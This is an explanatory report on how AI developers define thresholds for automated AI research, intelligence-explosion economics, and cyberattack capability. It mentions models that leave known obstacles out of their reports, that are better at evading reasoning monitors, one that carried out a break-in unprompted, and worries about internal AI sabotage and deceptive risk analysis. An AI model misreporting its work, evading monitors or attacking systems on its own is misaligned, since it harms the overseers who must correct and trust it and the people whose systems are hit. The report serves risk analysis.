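| Google, February 2025 | Autonomy level 1 | Fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost |

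### An assistant for every researcher, then a fivefold speed-up

OpenAI's High level depends on how much a model helps the company's own researchers, compared with the help they had in 2024. Because that baseline is fixed, the threshold does not rise as researchers get used to better tools. Testing the model on its own can only approximate how much it helps them. A model might do very well on set research problems and still save researchers little time if they have to check everything it produces.

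OpenAI treats the High threshold mainly as a deadline for its own preparations. It believes it will need large investments in safety research, operations and security by the time a model reaches Critical, so it wants to have made significant progress on them by the time a model reaches High.

OpenAI's safeguards for self-improvement at High are modest given the purpose of the level. The framework's main table requires only security controls. For hacking at the same level, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions, before large-scale use inside the company. The difference is strange, because a model that automates AI research would do most of that work inside the company. OpenAI partly fills this gap elsewhere in the framework. If a model at High in any category can also carry out long sequences of actions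 without direction, one listed response is to require a report on safeguards against misalignment.

In May 2025, Anthropic wrote that the threats at its old lower level generally involved AI systems carrying out sabotage within the company, and did not depend on anyone stealing the model. If that is right, controls designed mainly to prevent theft would not address most of these threats.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it is capable of recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. Either of two signs is enough. The "leading indicator" is an AI agent that is superhuman as a research scientist, which developers could in theory recognise before progress speeds up. The "lagging indicator" is that model generations arrive five times faster than in 2024. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, two of its early reasoning models.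 Its example of the faster pace is one generation in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks per generation in 2024.

OpenAI fears that at this speed its oversight practices would no longer be enough to identify and manage new risks, including the loss of human control over the AI system. A company that produced a generation every four weeks and published risk reports as often as Anthropic does, every three to six months, would go through roughly three to six generations between reports.

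### Twice the productivity is not twice the progress

Anthropic has had more trouble than OpenAI defining acceleration. Version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, described a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic later explained that readers had pointed out an ambiguity: AI might double the rate at which AI systems improve, or it might double the productivity of the people improving them. In version 3.1, in April, Anthropic said that it meant the rate of improvement in AI systems.

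The difference is large because research usually has diminishing returns. Twice as many researchers will sometimes duplicate each other's work, wait for the same computers or pursue weaker ideas. A simple way to express this is

progress per year = constant × (research labour)^k

where k is a number between 0 and 1. If k is 0.5, progress varies with the square root of labour. Doubling every researcher's productivity is like doubling the labour, which multiplies progress by the square root of 2, or about 1.41. Two years' worth of progress would then take about 17 months. On the productivity reading, the company would have crossed Anthropic's threshold, but on the reading that Anthropic intended it would still be well short.

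Under the same rule, a company would need four times the labour to double its rate of progress, and 25 times to reach OpenAI's fivefold speed-up. With a less favourable k of 0.3, it would need about 10 times and more than 200 times. These values of k are only illustrations, since nobody knows the right one for AI research. OpenAI's High level can also be far from its Critical one. If giving each researcher an excellent assistant roughly doubled the available labour, progress would be 41% faster under the square-root rule.

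An example from Anthropic shows that the threshold is more demanding than it first appears. In it, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power as the year before, and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as effective, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Two normal years give 9 × 9, or 81, so doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold scaleup in one year.

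Extending Anthropic's example shows that a company could see an enormous change in how its researchers work long before it met Anthropic's test. AI researchers can improve algorithms much faster than anyone can build chip factories. If computing power still only triples, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three years of normal algorithmic progress in one. Under the square-root rule, tripling the pace of algorithmic work takes nine times the research labour.

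### What Anthropic's threshold now requires

Under Anthropic's current policy, a model also crosses the threshold if it could fully substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. This criterion does not depend on measuring progress. A model that could do all the work at ten times the cost of the human staff would not meet it, but might soon do so if it became cheaper to run.

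This threshold is far above the one Anthropic dropped in February, which concerned only entry-level work. Anthropic has no formal research threshold between a model that can replace a new recruit and one that can replace the whole research staff. The company concedes in the policy that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards. It had already conceded this in April, but the July version still has no such threshold.

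Anthropic has an earlier trigger for disclosure. If it deploys an internal model for large-scale, fully autonomous research, and the model is still in use on the date the next Risk Report describes, that report must cover it. This gives outsiders some warning but does not require Anthropic to slow down.

In July, Anthropic changed the test for accelerated progress again. The April version compared the actual rate of progress with the rate Anthropic would expect without a significant contribution from AI to research. The actual rate must now be double that expected rate and also double the fastest rate Anthropic has observed over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.

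Suppose, for example, that AI progress once ran at 10 points a year on some scale without AI help. The easy discoveries then run out, and the rate would fall to 4, but AI systems doing research keep it at 10. Progress is then 2.5 times what it would be without AI, which is enough to pass the speed test in the April wording. To pass under the July wording, progress would have to reach 20 points a year.

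Anthropic changed the wording because it wants to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and a steady trend is more likely to continue than to accelerate. The new wording is better for that purpose, but it leaves out a different problem. In the example, AI systems are now responsible for most of the progress even though the pace has not changed, so people at the company might understand much less of what goes into the next model than they used to. Anthropic's separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings could cover this case, so the omission is less serious than it would be in a policy with only one threshold.

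Anthropic also raised the standard of evidence about where the trend is heading. In April it was enough that continued progress "could lead to" greater acceleration, but since July greater acceleration must seem likely. Anthropic still requires only that AI could plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of the doubling. This is sensible because a company that doubles its staff, buys more chips and automates its research in the same year will probably never be able to determine exactly how much each contributed.

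Google's two levels resemble the two routes in Anthropic's policy, one based on the speed of progress and the other on replacing researchers. Google gave no figure for a "substantial" acceleration, so readers cannot tell whether a 30% increase would be enough. Its autonomy level seems easier to test, because Google could give a model one team's work for a few months and compare the results. Replacing a single team is also a much lower threshold than replacing Anthropic's whole research staff.

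### How the latest models rate

In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated all three GPT-5.6 models (Sol, Terra and Luna) below High for self-improvement. On 17 November, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as OpenAI's new frontier model for the hardest projects and Sol as an efficient model for everyday work. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol below High, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

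OpenAI described GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model at the High level that it was releasing externally. GPT-6 Astra, which had prompted talk of an AGI era ten weeks earlier, was therefore below High. That fits Pachocki's comparison of it to an intern, since the High threshold is set at the level of a mid-career engineer. OpenAI's statement covered only external releases, so the company may already have been using a High model internally.

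The two GPT-6.2 models differ in only one tracked category, self-improvement. Both are at Critical for cybersecurity and at High for biological and chemical risks. Evidently a model can break into well-defended computer systems without being as useful to a research team as a good engineer. This is another reason to be wary of a single threshold for general intelligence, which would have to average abilities that developers find at different levels in the same model.

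The structure of the GPT-6.2 card suggests that OpenAI has done more to define tests for High capability in self-improvement than for Critical, the level at which it has promised to halt development. The card has a section on self-improvement evaluations for High, followed by "additional informational assessments" that may bear on Critical, but no section devoted to Critical. For biology, it has a separate section on evaluations for each level, and for cybersecurity it has one on evaluations for Critical.

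Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High "rather than dodging". He also noted that the company had increased its monitoring and checked the model's alignment, but he did not expect these steps to be enough when they mattered most. OpenAI found that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, and that GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. These findings give some reason for concern, especially because the models' reports may influence how researchers build the next model.

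The same problem affects the evidence for the thresholds. Anthropic warns that once AI can automate research, AI systems may also do much of the analysis behind the company's risk assessments. If those systems are also good at deception, much of the key evidence could be suspect. Anthropic therefore calls for very high standards of evidence at this threshold. A biological-weapons test is much less vulnerable to this problem, as long as people design it and score the answers.

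Anthropic made its clearest public statement about its own position in February 2026, when it said the old lower threshold was becoming increasingly hard to rule out for Claude Opus 4.6. It wrote that the assessments it needed were "more subjective than we would like".

That statement is little evidence of how close Anthropic is to its present threshold. A model might nearly be able to do a new recruit's work and still be far from replacing everyone or doubling the pace of the whole field. But the statement does show that even the easier question of whether a model could do a recruit's work had become largely a matter of judgment. The present threshold requires harder judgments, such as how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help.

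### Whether OpenAI's Critical level would trigger in time

OpenAI's lagging indicator might trigger too late. This part of the definition applies only after the fivefold pace has continued "sustainably for several months". If that means three months, OpenAI would already have produced about three generations of models at four weeks each, which would have taken more than a year at the 2024 pace. OpenAI warns that dangers could emerge faster than its oversight can handle, and that might already have happened by the time it could confirm the speed-up.

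A company has good reason to wait for some confirmation, because a single quick generation could result from a new data centre, a lucky discovery or an early release. If it halted development every time two models appeared close together, it would often halt for harmless reasons and would probably soon abandon the rule.

The criticism that OpenAI's Critical threshold would be met too late applies only to the lagging indicator, which is one of two alternatives. OpenAI would also have to treat a superhuman research agent as Critical, even if progress had not yet accelerated. The High level is meant to give an even earlier warning.

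But this defence depends on the leading indicator, which is very vague. OpenAI does not say whether "superhuman" means better than a typical researcher, its best researcher or a whole team. A model might run experiments faster than any person but choose worse questions to investigate, and OpenAI's framework does not explain how to weigh speed against choice of questions. OpenAI also does not say how much the agent may cost to run, whereas Anthropic is clear on this point.

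The lagging indicator is less exact than its numbers make it look, because it depends on what counts as a generation. OpenAI published its cards for GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 on 9 July, 3 September and 17 November 2026, with gaps of eight weeks and just under eleven weeks. If each step were as large as the one from o1 to o3, OpenAI would be moving at about twice its 2024 pace. If only the change to GPT-6 was that large, we could infer very little about the pace from these dates. Release dates are also poor evidence of how long development took. OpenAI could make the indicator much clearer by naming a set of benchmarks and how much improvement on them counts as one generation.

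The gap between OpenAI's levels may matter more than either of these faults. A model that made AI research progress two, three or four times as fast for a year would not meet the lagging indicator. Unless OpenAI also judged it a superhuman researcher, it would remain at High, where the framework requires little beyond security controls. Anthropic would consider its threshold crossed if the pace of progress doubled, AI was plausibly responsible and the trend seemed likely to accelerate further. It can also act on a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed. Anthropic's threshold is clearly better on timing, but its promised response is weaker than OpenAI's promise to halt.

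The remaining complaint is that OpenAI's own leaders decide whether a model has reached Critical. They do so for every category, but self-improvement is unusually hard for outsiders to check. An independent laboratory can test a released model's hacking skills, but it cannot easily find out how long OpenAI took to train its latest internal model, how much of the work AI did, or how fast the researchers would have gone without it.

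The November rating is weak evidence that OpenAI will report unwelcome results about itself, because GPT-6.2 Astra was already at Critical for cybersecurity and a High rating for self-improvement added few obligations. A Critical rating for self-improvement could oblige OpenAI to halt development just when its research was moving faster than ever. OpenAI could still make that rating decision itself, and an outside auditor could check it if given access to training dates, computing budgets and records of what the AI agents did.

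## How self-improvement could make progress accelerate

OpenAI and Anthropic set thresholds for automated research because AI might speed up its own development. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in detail that this could happen. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop modern neural networks, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. They describe the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed, but think it is strong enough that governments should prepare.

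### The feedback loop

The loop begins when an AI system does work that a researcher would otherwise have done, such as writing code, monitoring an experiment or finding a fault, so the company gets through more research with the same staff. A better system can do more kinds of task, and do each one faster, which has much the same effect as hiring people. This larger workforce of people and machines then builds a still better system, which adds to the workforce again when the company puts it to work.

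Older technologies have similar feedback loops. Engineers have used fast computers to design faster chips, for example, but people still did much of the design work, so a better computer helped with only part of it. If AI systems take over one research task after another, each software improvement will speed up a larger share of the work that leads to the next one.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of 20 million AI researchers, whereas frontier companies employ thousands. The chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in attempts lasting up to eight hours, and dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, the range is 2 million to 200 million.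 The estimate assumes that a system as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems, and it leaves no chips for serving customers. Millions of copies of one system would probably also have many of the same ideas.

AI could speed up progress in hardware too. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Ray Solomonoff in 1985, and later Hans Moravec, modelled AI labour that speeds up the improvement of computer chips. That loop is slow because building factories, manufacturing the chips and installing them in data centres takes years. A company can use better software almost immediately. Chan and colleagues therefore concentrate on whether software improvements alone could cause an explosion while the stock of chips stays roughly the same.

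### When progress speeds up and when it fades

The workforce grows, but each new improvement may be harder to find than the last. Economists have a standard way to weigh these two effects, which they developed to study growth in the whole economy:

growth rate of A = constant × L^a × A^(−b)

Here A is the level of software, for example how much useful work a company can get from a given amount of computing power, and L is the amount of research labour. The exponent a measures how much extra labour helps, and a = 0.5 gives the square-root rule used earlier to compare the thresholds. The exponent b measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as software improves.

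While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. After full automation, L depends on the software itself. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. Replacing L with A in the formula gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^(a − b)

Researchers usually compare a and b as a ratio, r = a/b, which they call the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, every improvement raises the growth rate, and progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, software keeps improving by the same percentage each year. If r is below 1, improvements continue but the growth rate falls. An r of 2 means that doubling research effort eventually makes software four times as efficient.

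This formula describes an increase in the number of researchers more naturally than an increase in their intelligence. Ord points out that, if A measures efficiency, the model describes a "labour explosion". It may therefore understate what could happen, since a company could also use its AI researchers to make smarter ones. A million mediocre researchers might never have an idea that one brilliant researcher would have, and nobody knows how many mediocre researchers the formula should treat as equal to a brilliant one.

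### Where the estimates of r come from

The most important estimates come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI. They studied computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by counting the papers published in each field, and measured results using existing estimates of how quickly better software had reduced the computing power needed for a given level of performance. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models.

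The uncertainty is large. The 90% interval for language models, about 1.1 to 3.2, is entirely above 1, but the other two, about 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, extend below it. Even these intervals leave out some possible errors in the method. Papers are a poor measure of research at companies that spend much of their time training models and publish little of what they learn. A count of language papers also misses ideas from other fields, such as the "residual connections" in today's language models, which owe a lot to work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume that the rate was constant.

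They also tried a method that does not depend on papers, using OpenAI's growth since late 2022. They estimate that the company's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled. To measure growth in research effort, they give computing power a weight of about two thirds and staff the rest. Dividing the logarithm of the growth in efficiency by the logarithm of the growth in effort gives an r of about 0.96, this time just below the threshold of 1. This figure is probably too low, because OpenAI also benefits from academic research, which has grown more slowly than OpenAI. Including that research would reduce the measured growth in effort and raise r.

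A different problem could make all the estimates too high. Researchers had more computing power every year during the period studied, and some ideas are much use only in large models. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which brings large gains with a lot of computing power but relatively small gains with little. If chips had stayed scarce, the same researchers might have achieved much less. A loop driven by software alone would face a similar limit, because its stock of chips would be roughly fixed.

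### From r to a tenfold speed-up

Chan and colleagues use these estimates to calculate that software progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. They assume that:

- AI systems have already taken over all AI research, and the year and a half starts from that point.
- Research labour grows in direct proportion to the level of software.
- Shortages of computing power and data do not slow the work.
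- Averages from Ho and Whitfill's three fields, 1.40 for a and 1.01 for b, apply to frontier AI and stay the same throughout.
- The first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, which is a recent estimate of the present pace.

With these values, a − b is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 3.4 and the third 2.6. The growth rate has risen tenfold after about eight and a half doublings. Nine doublings take 17 months in total, and progress that takes a year at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

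The figure of a year and a half depends on the separate values of a and b as well as on r, and the value of a, 1.40, is unusually high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Economists normally assume that a is at most 1, to allow for duplicated work. If a were 1 and r were unchanged, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. Under the square-root rule, it would take about 44 months. Progress would accelerate in all three cases, but governments would have more than twice as long to respond in the slowest case as in the fastest.

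The tenfold figure also applies only to software. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which simulates such a loop, attributes half of recent AI progress to better software and half to additional computing power. If that is right, and computing power keeps growing as before, a tenfold speed-up in software would make overall AI progress 5.5 times as fast. A year's progress would then take nine or ten weeks, rather than the five it would take if all AI progress were ten times as fast.

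The calculation is cautious in one respect, because it starts from today's pace, although a company that had just automated its research might suddenly have the equivalent of millions of researchers. Progress could then surge even with r below 1, since r mainly determines what happens in the long run, as Ho and Whitfill say. The company could have a very fast year and then slow down as ideas became harder to find, but its AI's capabilities might outpace its safeguards during that year.

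### Shortages of computing power

Researchers test ideas by training models, so a company with millions of AI researchers might not have enough chips for their experiments. This is probably the strongest objection to a software-driven explosion.

Ho and Whitfill calculated how much a fixed stock of chips could matter. If computing power has a weight of two thirds in research effort, a 1% increase in labour alone raises total effort by only a third of 1%, so r falls to a third of its original value. Estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.6, and progress fades. Only the very top of the interval for language models stays above 1.

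But better software can also reduce the computing power an experiment needs. If that amount halves, a company can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. Labour and experiments then both grow with A, and the original r applies again. This works as long as researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size. If they have to test ideas at close to the scale of the largest models, and those models keep growing, the savings do not let them run more tests.

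The data do not yet show which of these cases is correct. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing power. They fitted two versions of their formula and got divergent answers. Chan and colleagues interpret the results to mean that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs. They add that researchers can already predict some features of large models from very small ones, and that AI researchers might get better at this. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much they discover, which would provide much better evidence than the growth records of four companies.

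Even a strict shortage of computing power can leave room for a large speed-up. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a formula that economists often use:

research effort = (½ × chips^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The equal weights are for illustration. When ρ is negative, neither input can fully replace the other. If ρ is −0.2 and labour grows without limit, the labour term shrinks towards zero and effort approaches a ceiling of 2^5, or 32, times its starting level. That ceiling would rule out an unlimited explosion, but it is well above the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical threshold.

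OpenAI's staff behave as if computing power is scarce. In August, OpenAI restricted experiments with its Astra models, and the share of chips used for them fell by 59% in a week. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), researchers moved most of that capacity to other models, and the total in use hardly changed. They evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting. The episode suggests that restricting one model may do little to slow a company's research as a whole.

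### Data, stubborn tasks and long training runs

Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text will probably grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. People may also be unable to write useful training examples for systems that are more capable than they are. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly overcome these limits with reinforcement learning. AI research is fairly well suited to this method because an agent can change training code, run it and measure the result. Biology is less suited to it because many answers require slow, expensive laboratory work. A self-improvement loop could therefore make AI systems much better at building AI systems well before it made them much better at designing drugs.

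Tasks that AI cannot do would also limit the speed-up. Suppose that AI systems do 90% of the work on a project instantly and people do the remaining 10% at the usual speed. The project then takes a tenth of the time, and faster AI systems can't reduce it further. By the same arithmetic, a fivefold speed-up requires a company to automate at least 80% of the work, unless it can skip or rearrange the rest. The limit rises if AI systems keep taking over the remaining tasks. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and colleagues in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research leads to an explosion despite such tasks. Nobody has good data on which tasks will take longest to automate or how much they will slow progress.

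Long training runs impose a different kind of limit. A frontier training run can take three months or more, and even a million researchers would have to wait for it to finish. Ord argues that the time needed to go once around the loop, which he calls the generation time, determines what kind of explosion is possible. If every generation takes three months, only four fit in a year. Each may bring a bigger improvement than the last, but the total improvement by any given date is still finite. If generations instead take 100 days, then 50, then 25, and so on, infinitely many fit into 200 days.

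The standard formula can produce impossible results. With Chan and colleagues' values, the doublings become so short that A reaches infinity about 19 months after full automation, less than two months after the tenfold mark. They recognise that this is impossible and that physical limits would take over at some point. Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without A ever becoming infinite. This happens if the increase in A per unit of time is proportional to A × log A, in which case the growth rate still keeps rising for ever. An r above 1 is therefore a reason to expect acceleration, but it is not a reliable guide to how that acceleration would end.

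A company might avoid waiting for full training runs by repeatedly improving one model through post-training, or by finding methods that reach a given ability with less training. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach could go. But the growing role of post-training makes the three-month training run less of an obstacle.

### How much of the work AI does now

By May 2026, AI systems were writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved for use, up from low single digits in January 2025. Anthropic also estimated the share of its research and development that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. That share rose from 1% or less early in 2026 to 26% in August. The gap between 80% and 26% suggests that the amount of code AI writes is a poor measure of how much research it does. A researcher may do most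 of the work without writing any code, by deciding what to build, having Claude write the program and interpreting the results.

To calculate the 26% figure, Anthropic weights tasks by how long they take people, but it relies partly on Claude's own ratings, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). If Claude's 26% share took no human time and the rest went at the old speed, the staff would get through about 35% more work.

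EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished an estimated 46% without human help in October, compared with 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of attempts to monitor training runs for problems, but only 25% of attempts to write the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they stopped giving agents tasks that were likely to fail, success rates would rise without any improvement in the agents.

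Measures of activity have risen even faster and are harder to interpret. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in the research organisation, rising to 5.7 in October. An agent can work around the clock, so 5.7 days amounts to about two agents running continuously for each researcher. OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But high-level planning was still a minimal part of its agents' work, and over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they had completed successfully in the preceding six months had required a human to intervene at least once.

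OpenAI's researchers evidently find the agents valuable. In a survey of 101 people about hypothetical trade-offs, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. If they judged correctly, a team with agents does at least as much as a team with two thirds more people and no agents. Under the square-root rule, that would make research about 29% faster. The median respondent would give up only 30% of the team's computing power for the same agents, which again suggests that computing power is harder to spare than staff.

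The most direct evidence of acceleration comes from METR, which assessed Anthropic in the autumn. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic's scores on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It also reports that METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the change. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling, which falls within that interval, but the threshold covers AI progress more broadly than one set of scores.

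This result is hard to reconcile with the other figures. Under the square-root rule, progress 1.9 times as fast requires about 3.6 times as much labour, which is difficult to get from AI systems that lead a quarter of the work. Perhaps Claude also speeds up much of the work that people lead, or extra labour brings larger returns than the rule allows. Scores on clearly defined tasks may also have improved much faster than research with less obvious goals. METR did not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public version, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

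Chan and colleagues conclude that productivity gains have not reached the level needed to set off an explosion but are probably approaching it, which seems a fair reading of the trend. Agents can do a lot of work without producing anything that improves the next model, so the steep rise in their use does not by itself support a stronger claim.

### Why many researchers remain sceptical

Some doubts about acceleration concern whether AI can generate and judge research ideas. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and choosing what to investigate, and often expected the second to be harder to automate. A PhD student said that current language models could not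 produce ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can recognise such ideas in advance. Two participants thought that generating ideas would be easy but telling good ones from bad would be difficult.

There is now some evidence on both points. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI systems were sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would work. OpenAI's researchers attributed the ideas they examined behind GPT-6 Astra to people, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers also complained about the agents' judgment and "AI slop". One had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last. The student's objection now looks weaker than it did in 2025, though helping with an insight still falls short of running a research programme.

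Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, makes a broader case against rapid takeoff. Lambert argues that each further task becomes more expensive to solve as scaling costs rise, and that AI is becoming more reliable at a wide range of tasks rather than superhuman at a few. He expects AI to be very useful to researchers without transforming any field. Rising costs are a form of diminishing returns, which the formula already includes, so they can prevent an explosion only if returns diminish fast enough to bring r below 1. The prediction about narrow fields now looks wrong in mathematics, where OpenAI released a collection of results from an internal model in October, with formal versions of many of the proofs.

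That release also shows how checking results could slow progress. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, but AI researchers may have to run an expensive experiment to find out whether a proposed improvement works, and another to find out whether it still works in a larger model. If AI systems produce ideas faster than anyone can test them, checking will take up a growing share of the time and computing power.

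Field and colleagues found that most of the researchers at frontier companies saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. To explain the disagreement, people at the companies said they had watched earlier objections fail one after another. Academics pointed to a long record of unfulfilled promises in AI, and more sceptical participants said that companies need to impress investors. The companies also tend to attract people who already believe in rapid progress, so their employees' confidence is weaker evidence than it might seem.

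The researchers disagree less than it first appears. Only two of the 25 participants clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement, and 20 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. In 16 interviews, participants expressed doubts about explosive growth on technical grounds, and in 11 they raised limits on computing power. The sample was not representative. Invitations went to 182 researchers, and some participants came through the interviewers' own contacts or other participants' recommendations. People who take the subject seriously were presumably more likely to accept.

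One researcher at a frontier company objected to the idea that somebody will one day switch on self-improvement and see it work, arguing that the process is already under way and will be gradual and observable. It is surely already under way, but progress that starts gradually could still become very fast. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the first doubling after full automation takes four and a half months, the same as today, while the ninth takes about two weeks.

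## Malware and cyberattack capability: the threat model and the first Critical rating

Hacking is the first dangerous ability that OpenAI has rated Critical, its highest level. In December 2025, the company wrote that its newest models had no plausible chance of reaching even the lower level, High. Less than nine months later, it confirmed that Astra had reached Critical. Criminals and spies already use AI to break into computers, so ratings for this ability can be compared with real attacks.

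### From malicious software to a whole attack

A serious cyberattack has many steps. The attackers study a target, find a weakness, get in, extend their access and then carry out their goal, such as stealing files or shutting down equipment. They usually try to stay hidden throughout. They use malicious software, or malware, for some of these steps. An exploit is a way of using a software flaw to gain access or control. The most valuable flaws are zero-days, which the people who could fix them do not yet know about.

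Threat models for hacking start with the harm, as the biological ones do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) suggests studying past disasters such as NotPetya, the malware that caused billions of dollars in damage in 2017, then looking for bottlenecks, the steps where attackers now get stuck. The forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

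AI can help novice and skilled attackers in different ways. A novice might get working malware that they could not have written. This increases the number of people who can attempt an attack, but the novice still has to get the malware into a worthwhile target and know what to do next. A skilled attacker mostly saves time, because the model can read unfamiliar code, search for flaws and adapt existing tools. The forum observes that most thresholds concern low-skilled attackers and barely cover well-funded expert groups, which could do the most harm.

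In the third case, a person supplies a goal and the model runs the attack with little or no further direction. Developers treat this as the dangerous jump because skilled people are scarce and get tired, and a team of ten can supervise only so many intrusions at once. If the model needs no supervision, the limit is the computing power the attacker can pay for. The forum warns that such systems could attack many targets continuously and overwhelm their defenders.

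A model that can carry out an attack on its own may also do so without being asked, as happened in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI plans for this risk as well as for malicious users. Safeguards that look for suspicious customers don't help when the customer has done nothing wrong.

Whether a model can write malware is a poor measure of how dangerous its cyber capabilities are. Criminals can already buy or copy malware, so another source may help them very little, and they still have to get it into a system before it does any harm. A test that simply asks a model for malware also mostly measures whether it refuses. In its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI reviewed past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that every one required skill in three areas: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough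 to spread the damage or avoid discovery.

### What the thresholds require

The table paraphrases the wording that the Frontier Model Forum collected in January 2026. It leaves out Microsoft's three lower levels.

| Developer | Level | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Remove the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice |
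| OpenAI | Critical | Without human help, build working zero-day exploits of every severity for many hardened critical systems; or, given only a broad goal, devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets |
| Google DeepMind | Cyber uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | Cyber 1 | Automatically break into a company-sized network that follows best security practice, from start to finish |
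| Meta | Cyber 2 | Automatically find and reliably exploit critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can fix them |
| Meta | Cyber 3 | Cause widespread economic damage through fraud and scams on a large scale |
| Microsoft | Critical | Help a low-skilled attacker find and exploit major flaws, or enable well-funded experts to use new and effective strategies on hardened targets |
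| Amazon | Critical | Help a moderately skilled attacker find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation, beyond what public tools allow |

Google's threshold is the hardest to test because it depends on expected harm, which testers can't measure with a hacking exercise. OpenAI's thresholds are closer to something a tester could observe. Meta's second level is unusual because it compares the model with the people defending against it. If defenders used AI to fix flaws as quickly as attackers found them, even an extremely capable model might never reach that level. This is a sensible way to think about the danger, but to apply it, Meta would need to know how fast the rest of the world repairs its software.

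Anthropic is missing from the table because it has no cyber threshold, but it still tests for hacking ability. An unofficial summary, *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, lists cyber risks among the threats Anthropic assesses.

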